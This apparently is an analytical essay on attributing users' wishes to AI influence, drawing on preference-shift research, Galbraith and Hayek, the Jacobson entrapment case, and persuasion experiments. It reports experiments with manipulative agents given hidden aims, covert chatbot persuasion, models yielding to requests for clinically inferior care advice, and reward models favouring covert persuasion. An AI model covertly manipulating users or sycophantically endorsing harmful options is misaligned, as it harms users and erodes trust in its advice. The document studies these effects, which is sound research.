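| Human adviser | 70% | 10 points | 9 points |

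Suppose a regulator investigates any adviser that shifts enrolment by more than 30 points. She would investigate this model if she compared its users with themselves in January or with people who used no model, but not if she compared them with users of the neutral model or customers of the bank's adviser. The choice of baseline can also change the verdict on a single customer. If a man wanted Y in January but would have switched to X after reading the newspaper, his wish for X looks induced when compared with what he wanted in January, but not when compared with what he would have wanted without the model.

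What users wanted in January is the easiest baseline to record, since the company only has to ask. But using it means attributing to the model the effects of everything else that happened during the year, including the fee cut. It can also hide the model's influence. If a model had kept its users from learning about the fee cut, 20% of them might still want X in December. Compared with January, the model would seem to have had no effect, although 35% would have wanted X without it. Carroll and colleagues' 2024 paper on changing preferences describes a therapy chatbot with a similar fault. The chatbot learns at the start that a user endorses his unhealthy thought patterns, and keeps encouraging them when he would otherwise have come to question them.

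The no-model baseline is closest to what people ordinarily mean by influence. Carroll and colleagues use a version of it, comparing a person's preferences with how they would have developed if the system had done nothing. They concede that "doing nothing" can be hard to define. A customer who couldn't use this chatbot would probably search the web, ask her brother or try another chatbot. If the other chatbot also pushes X, removing the first one changes nothing, so its measured influence is zero even though it persuaded her.

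A neutral model avoids that problem but is hard to define, since even a fair description of two plans has to put one of them first. Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, use the same model without the commercial intervention as their baseline. Comparing against that baseline measures what the advertiser's intervention changed, but not any tendency to favour X that the model already had. Qiu and Mei also note that commercial framing and a model's own biases are hard to tell apart, because both work through emphasis and omission.

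Comparing the model with a real adviser is useful because customers could have gone to that adviser instead. A customer who would have heard much the same at her bank has little reason to complain about this model. But if the bank's adviser earns a commission on plan X, the 9-point difference means only that the model is slightly more persuasive than someone paid to sell that plan.

The online post *Optimisation in manipulating humans* suggests varying the AI's aims to see whether people's final values change with them. For plan X, we would retrain the model to favour Y and check whether its users then wanted Y. This test needs no neutral model. However, the post also points out that an AI with almost any aim would benefit from making people accept whatever it suggests. Varying the aim wouldn't expose this change, because many different aims would lead to it.

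### Estimating preferences that nobody observed

Nobody can watch the same customer live through the year both with and without the model. In their 2022 paper on recommender systems, Carroll and colleagues try to estimate the missing version from records of what people saw and chose:

1. They collect histories of the items a recommender showed each user and the item the user picked each time.
2. They train a neural network to infer a user's current preferences from her history. Since nobody observes preferences directly, they train it on choices. The inferred preferences, combined with an assumed rule for how people choose, have to predict what she picks next.
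3. To see the effect of a different recommender, they let it select the next list, simulate the user's choice, add that choice to her history and repeat.
4. They run the simulation many times and average the results.

This procedure predicts how a new recommender would affect users from now on. Attribution has to start from a user's earlier preferences, because the old recommender has already affected her current ones. Carroll and colleagues describe an additional network that infers a user's initial preferences from her later behaviour. The simulation can then start from those preferences, as if she had used the other recommender all along.

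"Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems" uses two baselines for what a user would have wanted without the recommender's influence. The first is her initial preferences. The second is how her preferences would have shifted "naturally", ideally with access to all content and full control over how her tastes developed. No user has that access and control, so the paper instead uses the shifts that occur under a recommender that selects items at random.

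The researchers tested the method on simulated users because they needed to know users' true preferences to check the estimates. Their data consisted of 10,000 ten-step histories, 7,500 of which they used for training. They represented a preference as a direction on a circle. All users started near 130 degrees but behaved more predictably near 80 and 270 degrees, which created an incentive for a recommender to move them. A recommender trained for long-term engagement drove them strongly towards one region. With random recommendations, preferences stayed more spread out and drifted the opposite way. So even in this simple simulation, what users wanted at first differed from what they would have wanted later without steering.

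The table gives the total value of the items users picked, according to three sets of preferences. The right-hand column gives the totals for a recommender that Carroll and colleagues trained to score well on all three.

| Preferences used to judge the items | Trained for engagement only | Trained on all three |
|---|---|---|
| Those the user had at the time | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Those she started with | −0.08 | 6.21 |
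| Those she would have had with random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The engagement-trained recommender did better when judged by users' preferences at the time, but by either baseline, the items it led people to pick had slightly negative value. Judging by users' preferences at the time misses this, and so does the counterfactual attribution test.

These scores rely on the simulated users' true dynamics. When Carroll and colleagues scored the engagement-trained recommender with their learned network instead, they got 1.28 by the initial preferences and 2.05 by the random baseline, both with the wrong sign. The network still ranked the two recommenders correctly overall, which is enough for a designer choosing between them, but an investigator who wants to know how much a model changed someone's preferences also needs the size of the effect.

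The method also depends on knowing how preferences lead to choices. Someone who clicks on a video may like it or may be bored enough to click on anything, and we can't tell which from the clicks alone. Carroll and colleagues think some assumption about how people choose is nearly unavoidable. In their simulation, getting this assumption somewhat wrong did little damage, but they expect real people to be more complicated, partly because beliefs about the world also change what people want. They also want data from many different recommenders, so that the network doesn't have to extrapolate to situations unlike any in its training data.

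A baseline would be even harder to set for language models. A random list of videos can plausibly stand in for having no recommender, but a random string of words isn't advice. For a chatbot, the practical options are another model, a human adviser, or a group of people who get no advice, and researchers would still have to choose which of these to use as the baseline.

### The same numbers in two stories

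Even a perfect estimate of what someone would have wanted wouldn't establish that this wish is the right standard. Recall Bob, from the 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues, whom an AI can turn into a conspiracy theorist. In each round, the AI either shows him conspiracy theories or leaves him alone. If it shows them, he becomes or remains a believer. If it leaves him alone, he has his original outlook in the next round. His two outlooks rate the AI's actions as follows:

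| Bob's outlook | AI leaves him alone | AI shows him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Original | +10 | −100 |
| Believer | −100 | +100 |

Under Bob's original preferences, leaving him alone for ten rounds scores 100, and showing him the theories every round scores −1,000. Under his preferences as a believer, the scores are −1,000 and +1,000, so the ranking is reversed. If we instead score each round by what Bob thinks at that moment, showing him the theories loses 100 in the first round and gains 100 in each of the other nine, for a total of 800, compared with 100 for leaving him alone.

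Carroll and colleagues then use the same numbers in a different story. A tired woman is scrolling on her couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. While she is tired, she doesn't want nudges. After exercising, she has more energy and wants the AI to nudge her whenever she is tired, even though she knows she won't want it then. Many people who side with Bob's original preferences will side with the woman's new ones. Others will find the trainer paternalistic, a risk Carroll and colleagues acknowledge.

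Under the no-model baseline, both influences are unwelcome, because without the AI Bob ignores conspiracy theories and the woman stays on the couch. A test that asked people afterwards whether they were glad of the change would allow both. Carroll and colleagues also consider allowing an influence only if it rates at least as high as inaction under every set of preferences the person could come to hold, which would block both. No rule that uses only the numbers and the possible changes of outlook can separate the two cases, because they are identical in those respects.

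The same is true of the causal diagram for plan X. The recommendation's effect on enrolment is:

P(A = X | do(O = recommendation)) − P(A = X | do(O = baseline))

P is probability, A is the model's action, and O is the model's earlier output. If we know the strength of each arrow, we can calculate the effect for any baseline, but the arrows don't determine which baseline is right.

The stories arguably differ in ways the numbers don't measure. Conspiracy theories are mostly false, while exercise does give many people more energy. Checking whether each person's new outlook depended on the facts, as with the traveller's layover, might separate the two cases. But someone would still have to decide that truth matters more here than, say, being left in peace. Carroll and colleagues also doubt that designers could include every morally relevant detail for a system that deals with all kinds of people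 and subjects.

The woman may also have installed the trainer so that it would push her when she was tired. In that case, her wishes before first contact included one about how the AI should influence her. Carroll and colleagues' formal model can't directly represent such wishes, but a chatbot could ask about them. A saver who tells it in January to challenge her whenever she is too cautious has given it at least limited permission to change her mind. If she is bolder in December, comparing her new wishes with her old ones leaves out her request to be challenged.

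### When there was no earlier wish

Some users had no preference before they asked the model. A 22-year-old woman who asks a model about her first savings has never heard of plan X or plan Y, so she has no earlier preference to compare with her present one.

Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, suggest that this is common even in ordinary shopping. They asked 25 people to imagine buying a sweater with an AI agent's help. For each of ten features, such as price, neckline and material, participants could state a preference, ask to see examples or ask for a technical explanation. All 25 asked for help with at least one feature. Participants who asked for examples went on to state a preference in 85% of cases, and those who asked for an explanation did so in 75%, where a case is one person's answer about one feature.

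Saracay and colleagues counted any written preference, however brief. Everyone who asked for help received it, so we don't know how many would have named a preference if the researchers had asked again without helping. We also can't tell from the percentages whether different examples would have led the same people to different preferences, which matters most for authorship.

CoPref, the model of users that the study supports, assumes that the shopper has a target item in mind, even if she can't describe it, and that this target determines her preference on every feature. It also assumes that examples and explanations make her aware of these preferences but can't change them. If real users were like this, the baseline would be the preferences that any adequate help would reveal.

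*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people often form their preferences on the spot. For example, people favour a medical treatment more when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, although the odds are the same. Kanwal and Tran conclude that asking people what they want is itself an intervention in what they want. If so, there may be no settled preference to reveal, and even the January survey could have changed what customers wanted.

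Each account is probably right about some wishes. A shopper's size is fixed before she talks to anyone, but her favourite neckline may depend on which sweater she saw first. Similarly, the date by which a saver needs her money is largely fixed beforehand, but her taste for risk may depend on which options she saw first.

When a model helps someone form a first preference, we can still learn something from the attribution test about whose wish it is, because causing a person to have a wish differs from determining what the wish is for. Suppose 100 people with no view on savings talk to a model, and 80 end up preferring plan X to plan Y. Three competent advisers with no stake in either plan each talk to 100 similar people, and 78, 80 and 83 end up preferring X. The model then caused its users to have a preference, but it made little difference to which plan they prefer. If only 30 of every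 100 had preferred X after talking to the other advisers, the model would have added a net 50 people to those who prefer X.

Equal totals aren't quite enough, since the model might have led the wrong 80 people to X. We should also check that those who will need their money soon tend to choose Y. If they do, the model's help doesn't prevent us from attributing the AI's action to the user. Her circumstances and tastes determined what she wanted, and the model supplied information she could have got from any good adviser.

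The attribution to the user is weaker when good advisers lead similar people to different wishes, because her wish then depends partly on whose advice she happened to get. But the model at most selected one of several wishes she could have formed, and didn't replace one that was more truly hers. What she does with the wish afterwards may matter more than how it began.

A model that tried to avoid all such influence wouldn't serve her well either. Saracay and colleagues also tested five models in conversations with simulated shoppers who had to learn what they wanted. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 received a shopper's full preferences at the start, it found the right item 94.3% of the time. When the shopper was still forming preferences, the two together succeeded only 27.6% of the time after five turns of conversation. The models often left shoppers knowing too little to recognise the right item.

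### Galbraith's demons and Hayek's novels

Economists argued about created wants long before chatbots existed. In *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of *The Affluent Society* (1958), John Kenneth Galbraith attacked the idea that producing more goods must be worthwhile because people want them. He argued that producers can't justify production by the wants it satisfies if it also created those wants.

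According to Econlib, Galbraith thought there was still a good case for satisfying wants that began in bizarre or frivolous ways. He imagined demons attacking a man every morning and giving him a passion for silk shirts one day and orange squash another. Galbraith would applaud the effort to supply these things. But if the man had cultivated the demons himself, and each purchase stirred them to greater effort, the man might wonder whether he needed "more goods or fewer demons".

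A developer is in a similar position if it defends its model by reporting that 95% of users got the plan they wanted. That figure would be good evidence that the model serves people well if users had formed their wishes without it. The evidence is much weaker if the model produced most of those wishes, though plan X may still be a good plan.

Friedrich Hayek replied to Galbraith in *The 'Non Sequitur' of the 'Dependence Effect'* (1961). He accepted that people are probably born wanting only food, shelter and sex, and learn their other wants by seeing what others enjoy. But he denied that this makes the learned wants unimportant. He thought that if Galbraith's argument worked, it would also prove that literature is worthless. Nobody would want novels if nobody had written any, and Hayek hadn't developed his own taste for Jane Austen independently. Schools deliberately teach children to enjoy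 literature and even employ writers to do it.

This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks an induced preference can't be the user's own, but a weaker one to Galbraith's point about justification. We can defend literature by what it does for readers, such as helping them understand other people, without relying on their desire for it. A developer could similarly defend plan X by its low fees, but not by demand alone.

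Hayek also distinguishes influencing a want from determining it. Each producer tries to make consumers like its products, but its success depends on its rivals and many other things, so no producer controls what a particular consumer wants. He concedes that Galbraith's conclusions would have some validity if producers could deliberately determine people's wants. In the original plan X example, the recommendation influenced users' wishes without fully determining them, since a quarter of those who had preferred Y still preferred it afterward.

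The concession matters more for chatbots than it did for advertisers in 1961. Hayek relied on competition among producers, and thought that even a consumer pressured by only one producer would soon learn from the more powerful example of other people. A user who takes all her questions to one model may hear few rival offers, and if her friends use the same model, their example may reflect the same advice. Whether Hayek's reply applies to her depends on how many independent influences she has, which is a reason to ask what she would have wanted with a different adviser as well as with no model.

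### Jacobson and the government's letters

American courts have had to choose a baseline in entrapment cases, where a defendant argues that the government led him to commit the crime. The best-known example is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Jacobson v. United States* (1992). In February 1984, Keith Jacobson, a Nebraska farmer, ordered two magazines from a bookshop. They turned out to contain photographs of nude boys. The order was legal at the time, but Congress soon made it a crime to receive sexually explicit images of children by post. Postal inspectors found Jacobson's name on the bookshop's mailing list.

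From January 1985, two government agencies wrote to Keith Jacobson as five invented organisations and a false pen pal. They asked about his sexual interests and condemned censorship. After 26 months, they sent him two catalogues of illegal material. He ordered from both, and officers arrested him after delivering the second order.

The Court overturned his conviction by five votes to four. Justice White's majority opinion accepted that Jacobson was disposed to break the law by the time he placed the order. But the prosecution had to prove beyond reasonable doubt that he was disposed to do so before agents first approached him, and that this disposition was "independent and not the product of the attention" they had given him. The majority found that the earlier magazines proved little, because he had bought them legally and said he hadn't known they would show minors. His replies to the letters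 showed certain inclinations but not a willingness to commit the crime. His order couldn't prove an earlier disposition either, since he placed it after the government had spent more than two years suggesting that he had, or should have, a right to such material.

The majority distinguished this from offering someone an opportunity. If agents had simply sent Jacobson a catalogue and he had promptly ordered from it, his defence would probably have failed. Similarly, a customer's request to join plan X is better evidence of her own wish if she makes it as soon as she hears of the plan than if she makes it after months of persuasion.

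Justice O'Connor, dissenting, argued that courts should use a later baseline, the defendant's disposition when agents first suggest the crime. The earlier letters suggested nothing illegal, and Jacobson could have thrown them away. When the government finally offered him illegal material, he accepted both times. O'Connor also worried that, under the majority's rule, a man who takes a bribe might claim that hearing the amount had created his disposition to accept it.

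The majority and the dissent agreed about which letters the government had sent and how Jacobson had replied. Their verdicts differed largely because O'Connor, in dissent, treated the government's preliminary letters as part of Jacobson's starting point. Someone judging a chatbot must also choose a starting point. Months of conversation about the timidity of savers count as the model's influence if the starting point is the user's first message, but as part of who she is if it is the moment before the model recommended plan X.

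Under the majority's rule, a disposition can exist before contact and can be independent of contact, but one can be true without the other. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Entrapment Proving Predisposition* contends that even crimes committed after the government's approach can be evidence of predisposition, provided they weren't a product of its attention. On this reading, the date a disposition arose matters mainly as evidence of whether it was independent. If a user began using the model in January and first wanted X in June, after reading a newspaper, her wish is still independent of the model.

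The Court could settle on a baseline because it had a specific purpose, which was to stop officials from creating a crime in order to prosecute it. It therefore made the prosecution prove that the defendant's willingness was independent of the government's efforts. One could apply similar reasoning to a company that profits from wishes its own model may have produced. The company would have to show that its customers wanted plan X independently of the model, perhaps with records of their earlier requests or data on similar people who never saw the recommendation. The analogy is limited because entrapment law decides whether the state may punish someone, so Jacobson could go free even if his order expressed a desire entirely his own.

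Some American judges have favoured a test in which the defendant's disposition doesn't matter. Chan Robles' *Entrapment* describes this "objective" test as one of whether the government's methods created a substantial risk that the person they tempted would commit the crime. A regulator could study a chatbot similarly by measuring how often its persuasion works on people who had no interest in plan X. That would be easier than reconstructing one customer's past, but the regulator would be judging the model's conduct and still wouldn't know whether the customer's wish was her own.

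## How far language models shape what users ask for

The plan X example used an invented number for how strongly the model's earlier output affected the user's wish. Researchers have started to estimate the real effect, some by reading conversation records to find out where users' requests came from, and others by changing what a model writes and seeing what people want afterwards.

### Tracing requirements through real conversations

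*I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (Kim, Mindel and colleagues, 2026) introduces CoTrace, a system that breaks each goal in a conversation into requirements that can be checked separately. For a one-day New York itinerary, one requirement might be a rest stop after lunch. The researchers ran CoTrace on 638 publicly available conversations in which people used chatbots for programming, data analysis, writing or planning.

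Models did only 11–26% of the work of shaping goals, depending on the task, but nearly all of the work of carrying them out. Their share in shaping goals grew as the goals became more specific. They rarely set the overall aim, but they created about a third of the requirements in academic writing, 38% in planning and 47% in data analysis. Many of the conversations involved older models, such as GPT-4o, so these percentages may not hold for current ones.

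Users also created requirements in response to what the model had done, and such requirements became more common as the conversations went on. One of the researchers sorted 30 user-made requirements by hand and found that 18 followed a draft, background material or a plan from the model. Someone who reads a draft and asks for a shorter introduction may have had no view about the introduction until she saw it.

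Autonomous agents created between 5% and 18% of requirements, a far smaller share than chatbots did. When Kim and colleagues made agents send a message before each action in simulated collaborations, the share of requirements the agents directly contributed to rose from 24.5% to 42.9%. A model that discusses its work may therefore shape the user's goals more than one that works silently.

People can easily misjudge who contributed what. Ten participants planned a trip with a model, rated their own and the model's contributions from 1 to 5, and rated them again after seeing CoTrace's analysis. Their ratings of their own part in carrying out the work fell by 1.8 points on average. Their ratings of the model's part in shaping the goals changed by 1.6 points on average, but some rose and others fell, so the mean fell by only 0.4. One participant agreed with the result but remarked, "I didn't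 necessarily make the micro decisions". Another objected that the analysis ignored the mental work of choosing among the model's suggestions. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have moved their ratings partly towards the numbers they were shown.

### What a transcript can't settle

CoTrace uses other language models to read each conversation. One splits every message into small actions, such as asking, suggesting or drafting, and labels each action as shaping the goal, carrying it out, or neither. Another acts as a judge. It lists the requirements and looks at earlier messages whose text is similar enough to have prompted them. A direct link between an action and a requirement scores 4 or 5 points, an indirect link scores 1 to 3, and creating the requirement scores the full 5. CoTrace then adds up the points:

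M(p, ρ, r) = Σ I(a → r)

Here r is a requirement, p is the user or the model, and ρ is p's role, either shaping the requirement or carrying it out. The sum covers every action a that p performed in that role, and I(a → r) is the score for the link between a and r.

Suppose a model suggests that a user think about fees, and she then asks for savings plans that charge less than 0.5%. Her request scores 5 points. If the judge gives the model 2 points for prompting it, the model has 2 of the 7 points for shaping this requirement, or 29%. Now suppose the model instead drafted a table with a fees column, and she made the same request after reading it. The judge's instructions class drafting as carrying out a goal, so the model's 2 points would count as carrying out, and the user would have all the points for shaping. The 11–26% range may therefore leave out some of the influence that drafts have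 on users.

A larger problem is that the judge sees only what happened, not what the user would have asked for without the suggestion. She may have planned to limit fees all along, and the judge could still see a plausible link between the suggestion and her request. The judge can also miss real influence. If the model never mentions plan Y, the judge has no message about Y to score, even if that omission is the reason she asks for X.

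Kim and colleagues checked 184 influence labels by hand and agreed with 95% of them. This is good evidence that the labels are sensible readings of the transcripts, but it doesn't establish what users would have asked for if the model's earlier output had been different. A counterfactual test has to set that output (O in the causal diagram) and observe the later wish (W), whereas CoTrace only observes both.

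### Changes in belief

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (2026) reports two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about social issues with an assistant that offered slanted completions. In a survey afterwards, their stated attitudes had moved towards the assistant's position. The issues included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

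*Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests how an assistant can influence people even when they approve every sentence they write. Its participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant had chosen which ideas they saw. The paper describes this evidence as not strictly causal. Its assistant was also openly opinionated, so a more neutral one might have less effect.

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found, in two survey experiments with 19,145 people, that conversations with leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. But experiments like these pay people to have a conversation they might never have chosen. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes.

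Researchers built a chatbot, let people get used to it for four weeks, and then randomly divided 3,160 of them into groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. The other participants used an unmodified chatbot, and at the end some of them had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

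Eight weeks of covert argument changed support for a $1,500 monthly payment by about 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for one open conversation. The covert estimate is uncertain, since the data are consistent with anything from a 1.6-point shift in the wrong direction to a 3.7-point shift in the intended one. On a more sensitive scale that combined three questions, the covert effect was 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the open conversation.

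The covert effect was small partly because 40% of the covert group never encountered the subject, even after Velez and colleagues added features to encourage conversations about economics. The brief mentions also did little to persuade those who saw them. Adjusting for exposure doubled the covert effect, but only to 0.068 standard deviations. People whose earlier conversations offered more openings for the argument encountered it more than twice as often as those with few openings, but their views didn't shift any more.

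This is evidence against the idea that a hidden instruction will inevitably change what users think. It is less reassuring about the user who came to see caution as timid, because she chose to discuss money with her model every week. Those discussions are more like the open conversation than like a passing remark about basic income.

### Changes in choice

Attribution also needs evidence about choices, because people can change their opinion of a policy without asking anyone to do anything. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people hypothetical decisions about purchases or emotional problems. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options, talked to an AI agent, and rated them again. The agent was either a neutral one that tried to help them or a manipulative one with a hidden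 aim of promoting a harmful option.

In the emotional scenarios, participants switched to a harmful option in 42.3% of cases with the manipulative agent and 12.8% with the neutral one. In the financial scenarios, the rates were 62.3% and 35.8% according to the paper's abstract, but 61.4% and 28.3% according to its results section. Giving the manipulative agent a set of established psychological tactics made almost no difference to how often participants switched.

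People may be easier to sway when a choice is hypothetical, because they have nothing at stake. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) therefore measured beliefs and actions separately, in nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants gave a view on a public policy, an investment or a health supplement. They then either talked to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which argued for one side, or read cards that favoured one side. Afterwards, they gave their view again and decided whether to commit part of a small bonus to it.

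The table shows results for a version of the model that had a hidden goal but was instructed not to deceive. The belief columns count people who switched from the opposite side to the one that the model or the cards promoted.

| Subject | Changed sides after chat | Changed sides after cards | Committed money after chat | Committed money after cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 62.3% | 35.2% | 59.9% | 52.1% |
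| Public policy | 45.7% | 31.5% | 14.6% | 12.1% |
| Health supplement | 40.7% | 46.3% | 9.9% | 9.7% |

Talking to the model changed many more minds about the investments than reading the cards, and it made people more willing to stake money. For public policy, it changed beliefs but had no reliable effect on donations. For health, it did no better than the cards on either measure. Because the cards were also one-sided, these differences measure what the conversation added to written persuasion. They would probably be larger against a neutral baseline.

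Akbulut and colleagues asked people to back whichever view they ended with, even if it wasn't the model's, with money. This measure therefore shows how willing people were to act on their final view, but not how often the model determined which action they took.

Another version of the model was instructed to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear. It used them in 30.3% of its replies on public policy, compared with 8.8% for the version in the table, yet the two versions changed beliefs about policy to a similar degree. Counting manipulative phrases is therefore a poor way to measure what users come to want.

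### Changes that last

People may change their minds within a week about a choice they made just after a conversation. Velez and colleagues measured the 21-point shift in their experiment with questions that people answered immediately after the open conversation, and Akbulut and colleagues measured every outcome in a single session.

There is some evidence that the effects can last for weeks. Before their main experiment, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which presented a favourable view to some and a balanced one to others. The favourable version moved attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, of which 0.101 remained three weeks later. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that conversations made people less confident in their political beliefs for up to 21 days, but that attempts to strengthen those beliefs failed.

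These results concern opinions, and language models might affect people's lasting preferences about their own lives differently. To study preferences for savings plans, for example, researchers would have to ask people months later which plan they want and make it easy for them to switch.

### Following the wish a user states

None of these experiments had a model carry out the wish it had helped to produce. Separate evidence shows that models respond strongly to stated wishes, sometimes when they shouldn't. *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 450 written cases in which someone seeks advice for an elderly parent, a child or an animal. A language model played the caregiver, who either asked neutrally or kept requesting a clinically inferior option. Another language model judged the advice.

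A single request had little effect on most models, but repeated requests had a larger one. Among cases where Claude Sonnet 5 first answered a neutral question appropriately, it gave inappropriate advice within five turns in 70.2% of conversations with a caregiver who wanted the inferior option, compared with 19.3% of neutral conversations. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 33.9% and 3.9%.

Each model's replies affect what the caregiver writes next, so these conversations soon diverge. To compare the models fairly, Mishra and colleagues also gave them identical conversation histories and looked only at the next reply. Across models and types of patient, agreement with the inferior option was 10.1 to 33.4 percentage points higher when the caregiver wanted it. Within each condition, every model received the same history, but the neutral history differed from the one with the requests. The comparison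 therefore measures the effect of requests made throughout a conversation, whereas the attribution test changes only what the user currently wants.

The measured size of the effect also depends on the judge. Two medical trainees reviewed a sample, and by their ratings inappropriate advice was 20.0 and 16.7 points more common when the caregiver wanted the inferior option. By the automatic judge's ratings, the difference was 46.7 points.

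These results show that models track what a user says she wants, which the attribution test already measures. They don't show where the wish came from, which is the other half of the problem. The researchers assigned the caregivers' wishes, but a model would have had no basis for replying differently to a real caregiver who typed the same words after talking to another chatbot.

### What user approval rewards

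Developers often train language models on people's ratings of the models' replies. They may first train a reward model, which predicts the replies people will prefer, and then train the language model to score well on it. If influencing users improves the ratings, this training will encourage influence even if nobody intends it. Oberman's worked example, in which an adviser earns more approval by increasing a user's reliance, shows how this could happen in theory.

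Velez and colleagues provide a small piece of evidence from real conversations. They took 437 opening messages from their covert group, generated new replies under the open-persuasion instructions, and scored the covert and open replies with a publicly available reward model. The covert replies scored 0.41 standard deviations higher, so training on such scores would favour covert persuasion over open persuasion. It might still favour an honest reply over both, since the comparison didn't include replies with no persuasive aim.

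Users may not rate an AI much lower for manipulating them. In Sabour and colleagues' emotional scenarios, 86.4% of participants found the manipulative agent helpful, compared with 87.1% for the neutral agent, although the manipulative agent led participants to harmful options over three times as often. The gap in helpfulness ratings was larger in the financial scenarios, at 86.8% for the manipulative agent and 97.5% for the neutral one.

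Ratings over a longer period might discourage influence. After eight weeks, Velez and colleagues' covert group was slightly more likely than the control group to say that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it. Training on whether users stay would partly capture this reaction, which training on the rating of each reply would miss. These studies show what approval would reward, but the researchers didn't train models on it. Researchers could test what models learn by training copies of the same model on immediate ratings, ratings a month later, and an independent adviser's ratings, then comparing how much each copy changes what its users want.

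### Measuring both halves together

A single experiment could measure the model's influence on a wish and its obedience to that wish. Velez and colleagues' set-up already has random assignment and weeks of ordinary use, so the main addition would be an action that the model performs for the user. Suppose researchers give each of 1,200 people £20 to invest in one of two real funds, X or Y, both of them suitable for beginners. The experiment could run as follows:

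1. Ask everyone when they will need the money and how they feel about risk. Ask only half of them which fund they prefer, to check whether the question itself affects the result.
2. Randomly assign 400 people each to a model that recommends X, a model that recommends Y, or a model that describes both funds even-handedly.
3. A week later, have a separate survey record which fund each person wants and why.
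4. Have each person send the model a one-line request naming a fund, and let the model make the investment.
5. Send the same requests to copies of the model in a test environment, changing only the name of the fund.
6. After a month, tell everyone which version they talked to and offer a free switch.

The fifth step is the attribution test. Suppose the model invests in X 97% of the time when the request names X and 3% when it names Y, a difference of 94 percentage points. Comparing the randomly assigned groups then gives the model's influence. If 50% of people want X after the even-handed description and 62% after the recommendation, and everyone requests the fund they want, the share of investments in X rises from 50% to about 61%. The experiment would show a 94-point effect of the present wish and an 11-point effect of the earlier recommendation, for the same people and the same action.

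Researchers could run each request with and without the model's memory of the first conversation, to show whether that conversation affects the investment other than through the wish. The free switch would help separate a lasting preference from a passing one. Because it follows the disclosure, it would also serve as a version of Christman's test. Researchers could add a group who talk to a human adviser, to see how much of the 11 points is specific to the model.

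With 400 people in each group, the experiment would have about an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point effect on what people want. Detecting a 1-point effect, like that of the covert arguments about basic income, would take nearly 40,000 people in each group, unless the researchers used a more sensitive measure than a choice between two funds.
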